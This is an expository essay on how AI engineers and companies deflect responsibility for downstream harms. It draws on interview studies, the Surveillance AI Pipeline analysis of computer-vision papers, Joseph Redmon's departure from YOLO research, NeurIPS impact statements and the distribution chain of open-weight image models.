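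In September 2025, a GitHub employee who signs as jessephus (2025) proposed moving the rule into a separate policy on synthetic media and AI tools, and GitHub adopted the change on 23 October. The policy now covers sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and non-consensual intimate images, but no longer lists disinformation. To judge a project, GitHub may look at how the developers have configured and marketed it, what its documentation says, which outside sites it links to, and "the nature of support provided by the project maintainers". GitHub's criteria thus now include a practice that the leaders in Widder's study adopted partly to get past a login wall. No published figures show how consistently GitHub applies the criteria, or whether abuse has fallen as a result.

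At least one project has since tried the kind of restriction that Widder's participants thought pointless. ComfyDeploy's *ReActor Nodes for ComfyUI* describes a face-swapping extension for a popular image-making program. The extension succeeds a "blocked" version and includes a nudity detector meant to prevent its use for sexual content. Its developer still tells users that they "accept and assume responsibility" by using it. A user who can program could presumably remove the detector, as the participants predicted, but the developer has at least managed to combine open code with a filter.

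Some American states have also begun to regulate the people who make these tools. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on fake intimate images and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies or developers. Tennessee makes it an offence to knowingly produce or distribute software designed to make such images. That law probably wouldn't cover a general face-swapping program whose makers discourage pornography. In Arkansas, the attorney general may sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards in place". A court there might have to decide whether a public statement and a strict forum count as reasonable safeguards when the program itself has no filter.

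## Engineers who see responsibility as someone else's job

The leaders of the face-swapping project could at least see what people did with their program when it crashed. Most AI engineers work much further from any victim. They make one part of a system and hand it to people who combine it with other parts, and they may never learn what the finished system is for. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 such engineers on four continents. Some worked for companies, from start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff, and others at universities or on open-source projects. Employers increasingly asked them to account for harms that their systems might enable, often through ethics questionnaires. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was someone else's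 job, nearly always someone outside their own team.

### How software hides its users

Widder and Nafus trace much of this attitude to modularity, the practice of building large software systems from self-contained parts. One of their examples is a power plant whose cameras detect people at its perimeter. University researchers publish a method for recognising people in images. Open-source developers turn the method into a free library that includes a model pretrained on general data. A systems integrator, a firm that fits components together for a customer, trains the model further on site and connects it to the plant's equipment. The plant's staff may adapt the model again if they have the expertise.

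The parts fit together because each has an interface, a description of what to put in and what will come out. For example, the library takes an image and returns the position of every person in it. The integrator doesn't need to understand the library's code. Programmers call this information hiding and have considered it good practice since the 1970s. The library's developers can rewrite all their code without consulting anyone, as long as the inputs and outputs stay the same, so specialists can work on different parts at the same time.

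Information hiding, which spares users the details of the code, also leaves its developers ignorant of its users. Code is easiest to reuse when its developers assume nothing about the program around it. To find people in an image, a user of the library submits the image but not the reason for the search, so a power plant, a shop counting its customers and a secret police force would all send the same request.

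Widder and Nafus think that modularity also becomes a habit of mind. Engineers who learn to ignore the code in the next module may also come to ignore the people the system affects. This ignorance depends on the situation, since the same engineers could see harm clearly when they stepped outside their professional role.

### Passing responsibility down the chain

The interviews included people at each stage of comparable chains from research to use, though they did not follow a single component throughout. One academic, near the start of such a chain, had developed a general procedure for making machine-learning models more accurate. He said its applications were "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning, and he did not believe his procedure added to them.

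Another participant near the top compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. He was taking the neutrality claim a step further back, disclaiming responsibility even for the gun's parts.

Widder and Nafus object that the academic's procedure would let someone commit a harm more efficiently, but so would faster chips and better compilers. If abusers gain no more from the procedure than everyone else, the academic has a reasonable case. The pipe-maker's case depends on what he knows, because a manufacturer who learns that a customer is arming a militia can stop selling to them. Someone who publishes a method has no customer to refuse, and so has to consider such users before publication.

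An engineer in the middle of the chain used an open-source framework and existing models to build demonstrations of machine translation, which he published for others to use. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it was open source. He did not check the translations for bias because his audience cared mainly about performance figures such as speed. He thought that any engineer who worked on translation would know about bias, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". His position is weaker than the pipe-maker's because he chose the framework and could have tested it, and because biased translation is an implementation harm, which he could have reduced with the skills he used every day.

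Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. The translation engineer said "the data input was taken from official available sources", without saying who had taken it. Yet his remarks struck the interviewers as statements of fact rather than attempts to excuse himself. He had begun the interview by apologising that his "very simple" project would be little help to ethics research.

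If the interviewer's impression is right, moral disengagement may be the wrong diagnosis, since someone who sincerely believes that bias is the client's responsibility isn't suspending a moral standard of his own. That impression can't settle what he felt, and people rarely recognise a comfortable belief as an excuse. Even so, adding responsibility for bias to this engineer's job description would probably achieve more than appealing to his conscience.

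Further down the chain, a technical lead worked for a company that sold virtual-reality services to defence clients. He knew who the customers were, and the company vetted them. He also worried that the products ran on headsets from Facebook, which he did not trust. Even so, he was glad that programme managers dealt with the clients, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Colleagues sometimes pulled him into conversations with customers, and he wanted to improve the process to stop this. Widder and Nafus point out that such an arrangement would keep an engineer who might object to training drone pilots from learning about that use in detail. Unlike the academic, who could not have known who would use his procedure, the technical lead could have asked a colleague, so his ignorance excuses very little.

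The participants generally believed that control over harm grows as a component moves towards a specific use. They are partly right, since an integrator knows far more about a power plant than the developer of a method does. But people at the end of the chain may lack knowledge that only their suppliers have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when someone combines several companies' components. The translation engineer assumed that the next engineer would know what to look for, but had not told them what he had left unchecked.

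Outside experts place much more of the responsibility on developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The median expert held developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing nearly all of these risks, and held users no more than moderately responsible for any of them. These ratings are opinions, and they don't necessarily contradict the academic. A general-purpose chatbot can write a swindler's letters on the day its developer releases it, but a procedure for improving accuracy can do nothing until someone else builds a system with it.

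### Growth and paperwork

Some participants knew their users but expected to lose that knowledge as their companies grew. One, who studied how customers used a machine-learning framework, knew all the current clients and did not think any of them did harm. He said that once the company released the framework to the public, it might have 10,000 clients, and it would be difficult to track what each one did. The virtual-reality lead said that someone from his company had met most of the customers in person, but that this "doesn't scale".

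Others treated growth as a reason to set ethics aside. One said his company was so focused on growing that ethical AI was "not really a big concern at this point". Another feared that raising ethics with every customer would create a "bottleneck" when the company was already losing business.

When a company stops getting to know its customers in order to grow, its ignorance is a choice, much like an open-source developer's decision to give up control. Large companies can still know who their customers are, as banks do when they check the identities of millions of people. One participant's company offered its framework both as an open download and through email registration. He preferred registration because "we know who they are, we can email them". An email address doesn't show what someone does with the software, but it lets the company ask them.

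Companies also divided up the work on ethics. One engineer had no time for it in his normal week because nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A researcher who talked to customers said engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although he might have known more about the answers. Teams had contractors write model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. At one company, executives cancelled two of a team's large contracts over ethical concerns. A participant who agreed with the decision learned of it from an announcement and wished he could have taken part.

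Bias and privacy received more attention than other issues. Scandals and laws had made them familiar, and a team can treat them as separate tasks with a clear end. It is much harder to make a task of deciding whether to build the system for a particular customer. One participant, who did AI research for the military, was more concerned about measurable bias inside cyber weapons (implementation harm) than about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to target (use harm), which he left to the customers.

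### What brought the harm back into view

Friends and relatives asked questions that colleagues did not. When one engineer told people that he worked in AI, they replied that he was "getting people killed and assassinated" with drones. He worked on a general-purpose framework and wasn't sure how far he was involved, but he admitted that "you can't say it's not true because it is true". The accusation was an unfair description of his job, but it made him consider his own part. Another participant wanted his employer to tell him where and for what purpose customers used his software. Staff who protest over military contracts have demanded the same information.

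Fear for their reputation had a similar effect. One company cancelled a contract after widespread reports that the customer was using the company's framework unethically. The participant who described this thought owners act when public opinion threatens their profits. Individual engineers also feared that a harmful use might "come back to" them.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged who had caused a harm involving an AI system. They tended to hold the developer causally responsible even when the AI had played a leading part. They also judged a developer who had skipped evaluations much like one who had run them and ignored the results for profit. A developer may therefore gain nothing in the public's eyes by not checking for harm. But concern for reputation mostly draws attention to harm that the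 public can see, as it did with the face-swapping leader who ignored the crash logs.

Contact with users made harm more vivid. A team that developed body-scanning technology tried it on themselves and shared their intensely personal reactions. One member said that trust between colleagues, rather than anything the company did, made it possible to talk about ethics. The team also held sessions to imagine bad experiences users might have, and changed the design after pilot studies. Engineers can stand in fairly well for a customer who finds a scan humiliating, but they are less likely to think of one whose husband demands to see it.

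An engineer at another company discovered a harm by watching videos that a potential client had supplied to train the software. Her team usually took on computer-vision work for quality control, but this client wanted it to track the actions of garment workers. The client called the project "object tracking", and similarly neutral wording appears in research papers. "It was a little sad", the engineer said, because the workers were there from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would analyse their movements to determine what they were doing, and would report anyone taking a break as doing nothing.

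Nobody on the team really wanted the project, and they kept giving it a low priority until the client withdrew. "Thankfully it didn't go anywhere", the engineer said. Widder and Nafus call this a soft form of resistance, and suggest she may have been the only person to inspect the footage. If the tasks had been divided differently, perhaps nobody who saw the workers could have influenced the schedule.

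The slowdown kept her team from building the system. It is unknown whether the client found another supplier, so the workers may have gained only a delay, or nothing. Because the engineers never refused openly, the client did not hear why they were reluctant, and managers who knew no reason for the delay could accept the next such request. A team can also stall a worthwhile project this way without having to defend its reasons. Still, an engineer who fears for her job has few safe ways to object, and this one harmed her much less than resigning would have.

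### Health care and anti-trafficking work

Some of the health-care developers Nichol and colleagues interviewed also treated harm as someone else's responsibility. One said bias was more of a problem in other technologies, such as devices, than in the clinical software they worked on. Another had not tried to improve certain outcomes because they saw that as a health economist's job. A third, Participant 26, had raised a possible harm with the company, but the company went ahead because federal law already prohibited that harm. This is a better reason than the other two, provided that someone enforces the law.

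These developers had more reason than Widder and Nafus's participants to leave decisions to the end user, who was often a clinician with professional training and a duty to the patient rather than an unknown client. More than a third of the developers had advanced degrees in medicine or another health field, though Nichol and colleagues could not say what distinguished those who accepted responsibility from those who deflected it.

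The two groups overlapped, and the same person can distance themselves from one harm while feeling responsible for another. Participant 26, for example, was content to rely on federal law but also said they probably wouldn't work for the company if its products did not benefit patients.

Participant 5 was one of the few who described taking action. A separate team was building the predictive models, and Participant 5's team helped choose what they should predict. Participant 5's team steered the modelers away from predicting cost, which is a tempting choice because the figures are easy to understand. A model that uses past spending to measure need will underestimate the needs of people who could not get treatment. Participant 5's team had this influence because the company had given it a say in the other team's work.

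People who work for a good cause also distance themselves from downstream harm, so commercial pressure may not fully explain the habit. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems against human trafficking. One technology developer said that the ethics of a tool are always a matter for its "applicator", because its maker can't know how people will apply it. An investigator who combined large amounts of personal data said that, after several rounds of validation, it was "up to the courts to decide". Courts can exclude bad evidence, but they can't help someone whose data the investigator collected and who never came to trial.

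Others in the same field designed their software to address their concerns. One organisation built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation, assuming that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has a quick-exit button and no user accounts, and its sessions reset after two hours of inactivity. A team that made a screening tool for workers decided not to collect photographs, although front-line staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great.

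Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people could act on their concerns when they had time, a mandate, and either experience in more than one professional setting or regular contact with the people affected. The team that rejected photographs worked at a research institute and spoke of the "luxury of time". With so few interviews, the pattern is only suggestive. Even the developer who left ethics to whoever applied the tools wished they had found a good customer and seen the tools through.

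### When people tire of objecting

Some practitioners accept responsibility and then give up trying to act on it. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners, describes "ethical fatigue". One had grown tired of raising fairness "when every meeting ends with KPIs [performance targets] and deadlines". Another spoke of becoming "the conscience in the room", which "gets heavy". Practitioners from under-represented groups reported more of this strain, because colleagues expected them to speak for everyone who was absent.

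Nine interviews about bias are weak evidence of how people feel about misuse. The working conditions behind the fatigue are better documented. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many describe understaffed teams whose members work beyond their formal roles and burn out.

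A tired engineer and a morally disengaged one may both stay silent in meetings, but they need different remedies. Ethics training might help an engineer who has never noticed a problem, but one who has raised it ten times needs a manager who will act on it. Malone-Gawu recommends that organisations share moral responsibility collectively so that it doesn't fall on a few individuals. Sharing it could easily diffuse responsibility unless the organisation also decides who will do what.

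The review by Deng and colleagues also suggests that practice has improved since the early studies. More companies now have specialist roles, routine fairness tests and better documentation. In one study, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But much of this progress concerns fairness and transparency, so it may have done little about use harms. Most of the studies predate the widespread use of generative AI or do not focus on it, and only two included controlled experiments.

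### Dividing the work without losing the responsibility

Engineers need a division of labour. One of Widder and Nafus's participants, a student who built software to detect cancer, did not know how X-ray machines worked and so could not judge the limits of his images. A radiologist would have helped him far more than a longer questionnaire. If every engineer had to anticipate every use of every component, nobody would finish anything, and most would guess badly. Modular software also tends to be easier to repair, although research on its benefits is mixed.

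The moral problem arises when people divide the work and leave part of it to nobody. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose four people handle a component, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous use if looking for one is part of their job. If all four look, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If each assumes someone else is looking, and so has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. One person with a clear duty to look would do much better than those four, at 50 per cent. The calculation assumes the four notice things independently. In reality they may share blind spots, which weakens the case for having all four look but not the case for giving someone the job.

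Engineers can't hand all responsibility for ethics to a specialist, because many ethical choices look like technical details. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents that write software in *(No) Separation of Concerns*. An agent that adds a feature also determines how long the program keeps personal data and whether a blind person can use the new screen. If a developer then approves a large batch of code without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody has made them deliberately. They recommend that teams decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a human, keep each batch small enough to review, and record who approved what.

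Widder and Nafus take their alternative, located accountability, from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. She began from the fact that everyone sees only part of a system, from a particular position, whereas ethics checklists tend to assume that an engineer can survey the whole. On this view, people have to answer for what they can see and do from their position, including what they could learn from, and ought to tell, the people on either side of them in the chain.

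The translation engineer would have to warn the next engineer that he had not checked his demonstrations for bias, though he would not have to foresee every use of them. The virtual-reality lead would have to ask the programme managers what the clients were training people to do. The pipe-maker might have very little to do, which seems right. But even people far up the chain can sometimes make misuse harder. One participant's team supplied tools for face detection, which finds faces in a picture, and removed parts that would have made it too easy to build facial recognition, which identifies whose faces they are. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work.

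Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put the idea into practice, depending on how much modularity a company wants to keep. The most cautious is to leave the modules alone and improve the documents passed between them. Each team that handled a model would add what it had learned about the model's faults and uses to the model's card. This would take little work, but people are unlikely to write their worst suspicions in a document for other companies.

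A more ambitious approach strengthens the relationships between companies. Buyers would ask whether the people in a dataset had consented to its use and what the workers who labelled it had earned. Buyers of physical goods often ask similar questions. Such questions may matter, since Deng and colleagues found that teams put more effort into responsible AI once customers showed a concrete interest in it. But a customer with a harmful purpose will not ask awkward questions, so suppliers have to question their customers too. If the computer-vision company had routinely asked what a client meant to do with its footage, the garment project might have ended in an open refusal.

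The most radical approach gives up modularity and builds software together with the people it will affect. The researcher Mary Gray and her colleagues did this with community health-care workers in North Carolina, meeting weekly for 19 months and biweekly for another six to create a patient intake form. Nobody could develop a compiler or a general image library this way, and Widder and Nafus acknowledge that it is unclear how these collaborative projects should choose the general tools they still need. Working closely with a customer also protects other people only if they have a say. For example, a factory's managers could meet the engineers every week and still want to time the workers' breaks. Widder and Nafus did not test whether any of the three approaches reduces harm.

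## How computer vision papers describe surveillance

The client who wanted to monitor garment workers called the project "object tracking". Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, use the same phrase for following anything that moves. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined how often computer vision research contributes to surveillance technology and how openly researchers write about it. *Nature* published the final version in June 2025.

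The team collected more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential conference in the field, published from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Patents cite earlier research, so these citations help trace how research moves towards products.

Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cite them line by line, and noted what kind of data about people each one dealt with. If a document dealt with several kinds, they recorded the most specific, so a method for finding faces in a street counted as analysing body parts.

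| What the document analyses | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people, such as their tastes or social status | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

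Ninety per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents dealt with human data. The samples are small, but both shares would still be large majorities even with a generous margin of error.

Whether all this is surveillance depends on the definition. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering, extracting or attending to data that can be connected to other people. This definition covers a car that brakes for a pedestrian and a program that labels the desks in a photograph of an office. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, note that scholars use both neutral definitions like this one and negative ones, which include only practices that involve harm, coercion or control. Kalluri and colleagues count documents using a neutral definition, but they then condemn the field as the foundation of "a paradigm of surveillance", a criticism that only a negative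 definition would support.

In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Luca Soldaini, a member of the team, answers the example of the car by pointing out that self-driving cars film passers-by without their consent and that police have requested the footage as evidence. So a benign system can later serve another purpose. However, police can only obtain footage that somebody has kept. The researcher who taught the car to recognise pedestrians did not decide to keep it, but could still have raised the matter. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that people would keep control of the data describing them.

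### Counting words in patents

The team had too many patents to read closely, about 23,000, so it measured the trend by searching them for 57 words and phrases. The list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "face", "hand", "office" and "recommend". The team counted any patent containing at least one listed term as a surveillance patent. According to the preprint, 50 per cent of the 1990s papers cited by at least one patent were cited by a surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79 per cent. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades, from about 330 to about 1,840.

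Most of that rise came from growth in patenting. The number of papers cited by at least one patent went from 664 to 2,327, so the number linked to surveillance patents would have grown 3.5-fold even if their share had stayed at 50 per cent. The increase in their share multiplied the number by a further 1.6.

The share also depends on the counting method. A paper joins the surveillance group if even one surveillance patent cites it, no matter how many other patents do. If half of all patents contained a listed word, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50 per cent chance of joining the group and a paper cited by two would have a 75 per cent chance, even if the research were no different. This may well have inflated the figures, because only about 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, a little under half, counted as surveillance patents.

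Some of the words are also ambiguous. A patent on sorting gravel might contain "hand" only in the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped "store" because it often referred to computer memory. Ten patents may be too few to reveal a misleading word. If a word misleads in a fifth of patents, there is about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten random patents include no misleading case. But the search must also have missed many patents, since the team's readers found human data in 86 per cent of those they examined. The word list therefore probably undercounts such patents by the study's own broad definition.

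The papers' titles are simpler evidence that the field has changed. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "semantic", "action" and "person" of the 2010s. One reason may be that the early systems could not do much with people. Garcia and Katirai note that poor performance kept AI out of most commercial and military use for decades. Lindsay Clark reported in The Register that Jathan Sadowski, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, attributes the field's focus on human data to corporate, military and police interests. Both explanations could be true, and word counts cannot distinguish between them.

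At 74 per cent of the institutions with enough papers to compare, most of the papers cited by patents were cited by at least one surveillance patent. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the team works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the largest producers of such papers. The word list was so inclusive, though, that it would have been surprising to find only a few institutions involved.

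### From a citation to a camera

Kalluri and colleagues write that papers are "used in" the patents that cite them, but a citation alone can't prove this. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) compares the wording of 2.9 million patents with that of 4.8 million papers they cite. In most cases the cited paper was not among the 1,000 earlier papers closest in meaning to the patent. Inventors often cite research as background, and American applicants must legally disclose relevant earlier work that they know about. A paper outside the closest 1,000 may still have supplied an essential part of the invention, so the finding makes use less likely but doesn't rule it out. A patent may also describe an invention that the company never builds or sells.

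News coverage tended to omit these distinctions. Scimex's headline, *Big Brother IS watching you!*, continues with the claim that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people". But the team chose its 100 papers only from those cited in patents, so they reveal little about other computer-vision research. The team also classified the papers by the data they analysed, not by their purpose. Some documents do state a purpose that most people would call surveillance, such as a patent that lists automated patrols of America's borders with Canada and Mexico.

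Garcia and Katirai investigated 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44 per cent of them. About 30 per cent of those with ties did not publicly disclose them. A sponsor with a defence business has not necessarily used any particular paper, but researchers who meet its recruiters at the conference can hardly claim that military interest in their field was unforeseeable.

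### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues noticed that the 200 documents they read often referred to people in general terms. One paper used "the term objects to denote both interactional objects and human body parts". A patent referred to "objects such as people and vehicles". A third document described a surveillance system that watches for people, animals and vehicles, then called all of them moving objects.

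These papers at least explained their terms, but others did not. One presented a better way to classify objects and never mentioned humans in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure included the classes "person", "people" and "person sitting". Another presented a method for finding the important regions of an image, and only its datasets showed that those regions included people walking on a pavement.

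Such wording can hide a surveillance use from everyone involved. Researchers who write "object" throughout a paper have no particular reason to ask whether the people in their test images would mind being tracked. Reviewers compare accuracy scores, which may count a pedestrian and a parked car equally. A journalist or regulator who searches the text for "face" or "surveillance" finds nothing. The team's own word search could miss a patent for the same reason.

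The word "object" is often accurate, though using it for people looks like euphemistic labelling in Bandura's terms. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a detector that draws boxes on an image. For each box, it calculates four numbers for position and size, one for how likely the box is to contain anything, and 80 for the different kinds of thing it might contain. It uses the same calculation to find a zebra or a person. Some programmers defended the word online when the preprint appeared, arguing that "object detection" is a technical term for recognising anything and that complaints about the word distract from what companies do with the technology.

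Kalluri told 404 Media that the usage was less innocent than it seems, because patent lawyers had made a concerted effort to establish "object" as a word that includes humans. That effort does not show an intention to conceal. A patent claim on a method for tracking objects covers people, cars and parcels at once, so lawyers have an ordinary commercial reason to prefer the broader word. Myra Cheng, another member of the team, made a stronger point in the same article, saying that the word, whatever its origin, makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

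Whether the word "object" misleads depends on what the method does. It is the natural choice in a paper on a detector for 80 kinds of things. In the garment factory, the only objects that mattered were the workers, and the general word left out the one fact an engineer needed to raise a concern. Many papers fall between these cases. Researchers could easily add a sentence saying that they tested the method on people, which would be more useful than abolishing the word.

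### Joseph Redmon stops, and YOLO continues

In Trinity College Dublin's announcement, Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the study, suggests that computer vision researchers could exercise "the right to conscientious objection". Joseph Redmon had already done so. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a free object detector that examines the whole image in a single pass. Its third version could process about 45 images a second, fast enough for live video.

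"YOLOv3: An Incremental Improvement" (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) ends with a discussion of what people will do with such detectors. Redmon jokes that the technology is at least in good hands at Google and Facebook, then pretends to remember what those companies do with personal data. He names the military as the other big funder of vision research, and a footnote discloses that the US Office of Naval Research and Google funded him. He hopes that most users are counting zebras or following their cats around the house. Although he released the code, he writes that researchers have a duty to "at least consider the harm our work might be doing" and to look for ways to reduce it.

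On 20 February 2020, Joseph Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ...". According to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, some researchers sympathised and others thought he was just the kind of person who should stay in the field.

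One of Redmon's remarks has circulated in a misleading form. *Code No Evil*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that he thought computer vision had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". Torkington (2020), in *Four short links*, includes the preceding sentence, which was about facial recognition. Redmon was rejecting certain uses of computer vision, which makes his later career easier to understand.

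Two months after Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research, other developers released *YOLOv4* (2020), which they reported was 10 per cent more accurate than his last version of YOLO and 12 per cent faster. They wanted a detector that would run on an ordinary graphics card, so that many people could afford it. By June, Import AI (2020) was describing another version from a different developer, and more have followed.

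Redmon's departure did very little to slow the spread of fast detectors, because the third version of his detector was already public and he could not recall it. The inevitability argument therefore looks strong in his case, at least as a prediction. But he said he left because of the impact of his own work, and did not claim that leaving would stop anyone else. His departure also gave other researchers a well-known example of someone who accepted responsibility for uses he did not control, though nobody has measured whether it influenced them.

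Redmon has since returned to the field. He now works on machine learning for the environment at Ai2, a non-profit research institute. He is one of the lead contributors to the model presented in *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which was built to analyse satellite images for charities and other non-profit groups. His talk for a workshop on AI and peace, *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (Redmon, 2026), drew on his thinking after he left the field.

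Satellite analysis is dual-use too, since a model that can map forests may also help find military bases. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) announced an open release, so anyone can download the models, but according to the software company Voxel51, the licence bars military use and use by extractive industries. An army could ignore these terms, though they might deter a contractor that has lawyers.

### Asking authors to state the risks

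Redmon made his announcement during a Twitter discussion of a new NeurIPS rule, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had just told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work. The section had to cover the work's ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad, though authors could state that the requirement did not apply to them. Redmon thought that if people took these sections seriously, basically no facial recognition research would get published.

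The conference's programme chairs later reported that about 9 per cent of submissions had left the section out, and that they had rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The rule did not apply at CVPR, the conference that Kalluri and colleagues studied.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a sample of 300 statements from 2020. They mentioned bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) compiles the statements from all the accepted papers and compares how willing different groups of authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. It concludes that authors need clearer guidance and better incentives. Authors have a reason to keep their statements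 bland, because describing a serious danger gives reviewers a reason to worry.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read 231 statements from that year for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). They looked at whether authors presented themselves as able to prevent harm and whom those authors held responsible for preventing it. This makes their study the closest equivalent to the interviews with engineers. All three teams worked from written statements, so they could not tell whether writing one had changed anybody's research.

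The recent version of the checklist requires authors to answer each question with yes, no or "NA" (not applicable) and give a short justification. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist. One question is whether the paper discusses positive and negative impacts on society. Under the guidance, authors should consider harm from a system that works as intended, harm from wrong results, and harm from misuse, which covers both use harm and implementation harm. Surveillance is listed as an example. The guidance also limits how far authors must look. Someone who improves image generators should mention deepfakes, but someone who improves a general method for training neural networks need not. Under that rule, the academic whose accuracy procedure had "potentially endless" applications would have to disclose little.

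Another question is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Authors may answer "NA", which according to the guidance means that the paper "poses no such risks". The International Conference on Machine Learning also requires an impact statement, but it supplies a standard sentence for papers whose consequences are the usual ones for the field. Authors who use it acknowledge many potential consequences and say that none needs highlighting.

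A standard answer such as "NA" is poor evidence that an author is avoiding responsibility, because it is often true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers release something with a high risk of misuse, and that 40 of these wrongly answer "NA". If the other 950 correctly give the same answer, 990 papers contain it and only 4 per cent of those are wrong. Investigating every "NA" would waste nearly all of a reviewer's effort, but accepting every one would miss 80 per cent of the risky papers. Reviewers need a separate reason to look closer, such as a dataset full of faces.

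The checklist also relies on how authors describe their own work. Authors who think of a tracker as a method for following objects, and of the objects as boxes on a screen, can answer "NA" in good faith. More concrete questions might help, such as whether they tested the method on images of people and who would want to use the results. But authors would still be answering after they had finished the research and often promised to release the code, so some universities have tried reviewing a project's ethics before funding it.

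## Image models, their licences and the sites that share them

After a developer releases an open-weight image model, which the NeurIPS checklist treats as high-risk, many other people can modify and share it. Stability AI, for example, trains the Stable Diffusion models and publishes their parameters on a hosting site. Hugging Face, the best-known such site, hosts AI models of every kind, while Civitai specialises in images and video. A hobbyist downloads a model, adapts it to one art style or one person's likeness, and uploads the adapted version. Others combine several adapted versions, and somebody builds an app around the result. A customer with no technical skill then uses the app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague.

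Everyone in this chain can blame someone else. The developer released a general-purpose model under a licence that forbids abuse. The hobbyist made a likeness but didn't ask anyone to create nude images with it. The hosting site stores what other people upload and takes down what people report, and the app's owner doesn't choose the photographs. The customer, if identified, can say that the tool was available to anyone. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, point out that the chain has two bottlenecks, because a few developers and a few hosting sites supply a much larger number of adapters, apps and customers. A new rule at one of these developers or sites therefore affects far more people than one hobbyist's decision to stop.

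Developers have given few reasons for their choices. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that it was up to users whether they behaved ethically and legally. The model came with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded it could switch the filter off. OpenAI had taken a more restrictive approach with its image generator DALL-E 2, released four months earlier. It kept the model on its own servers, removed sexual images from the training data and blocked explicit requests. Users still generated some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make fake intimate images of particular people.

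The developers of newer video models have disclosed even less. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten popular open-weight models. They found no mention of a staged release or of any safeguard against sexual misuse added after training, and only one technical report, for Cosmos, describes testing for sexual content. They wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply. Without more disclosure, outsiders cannot tell which developers are careful. Some may have published more in other languages, though, and a company that describes its precautions invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids.

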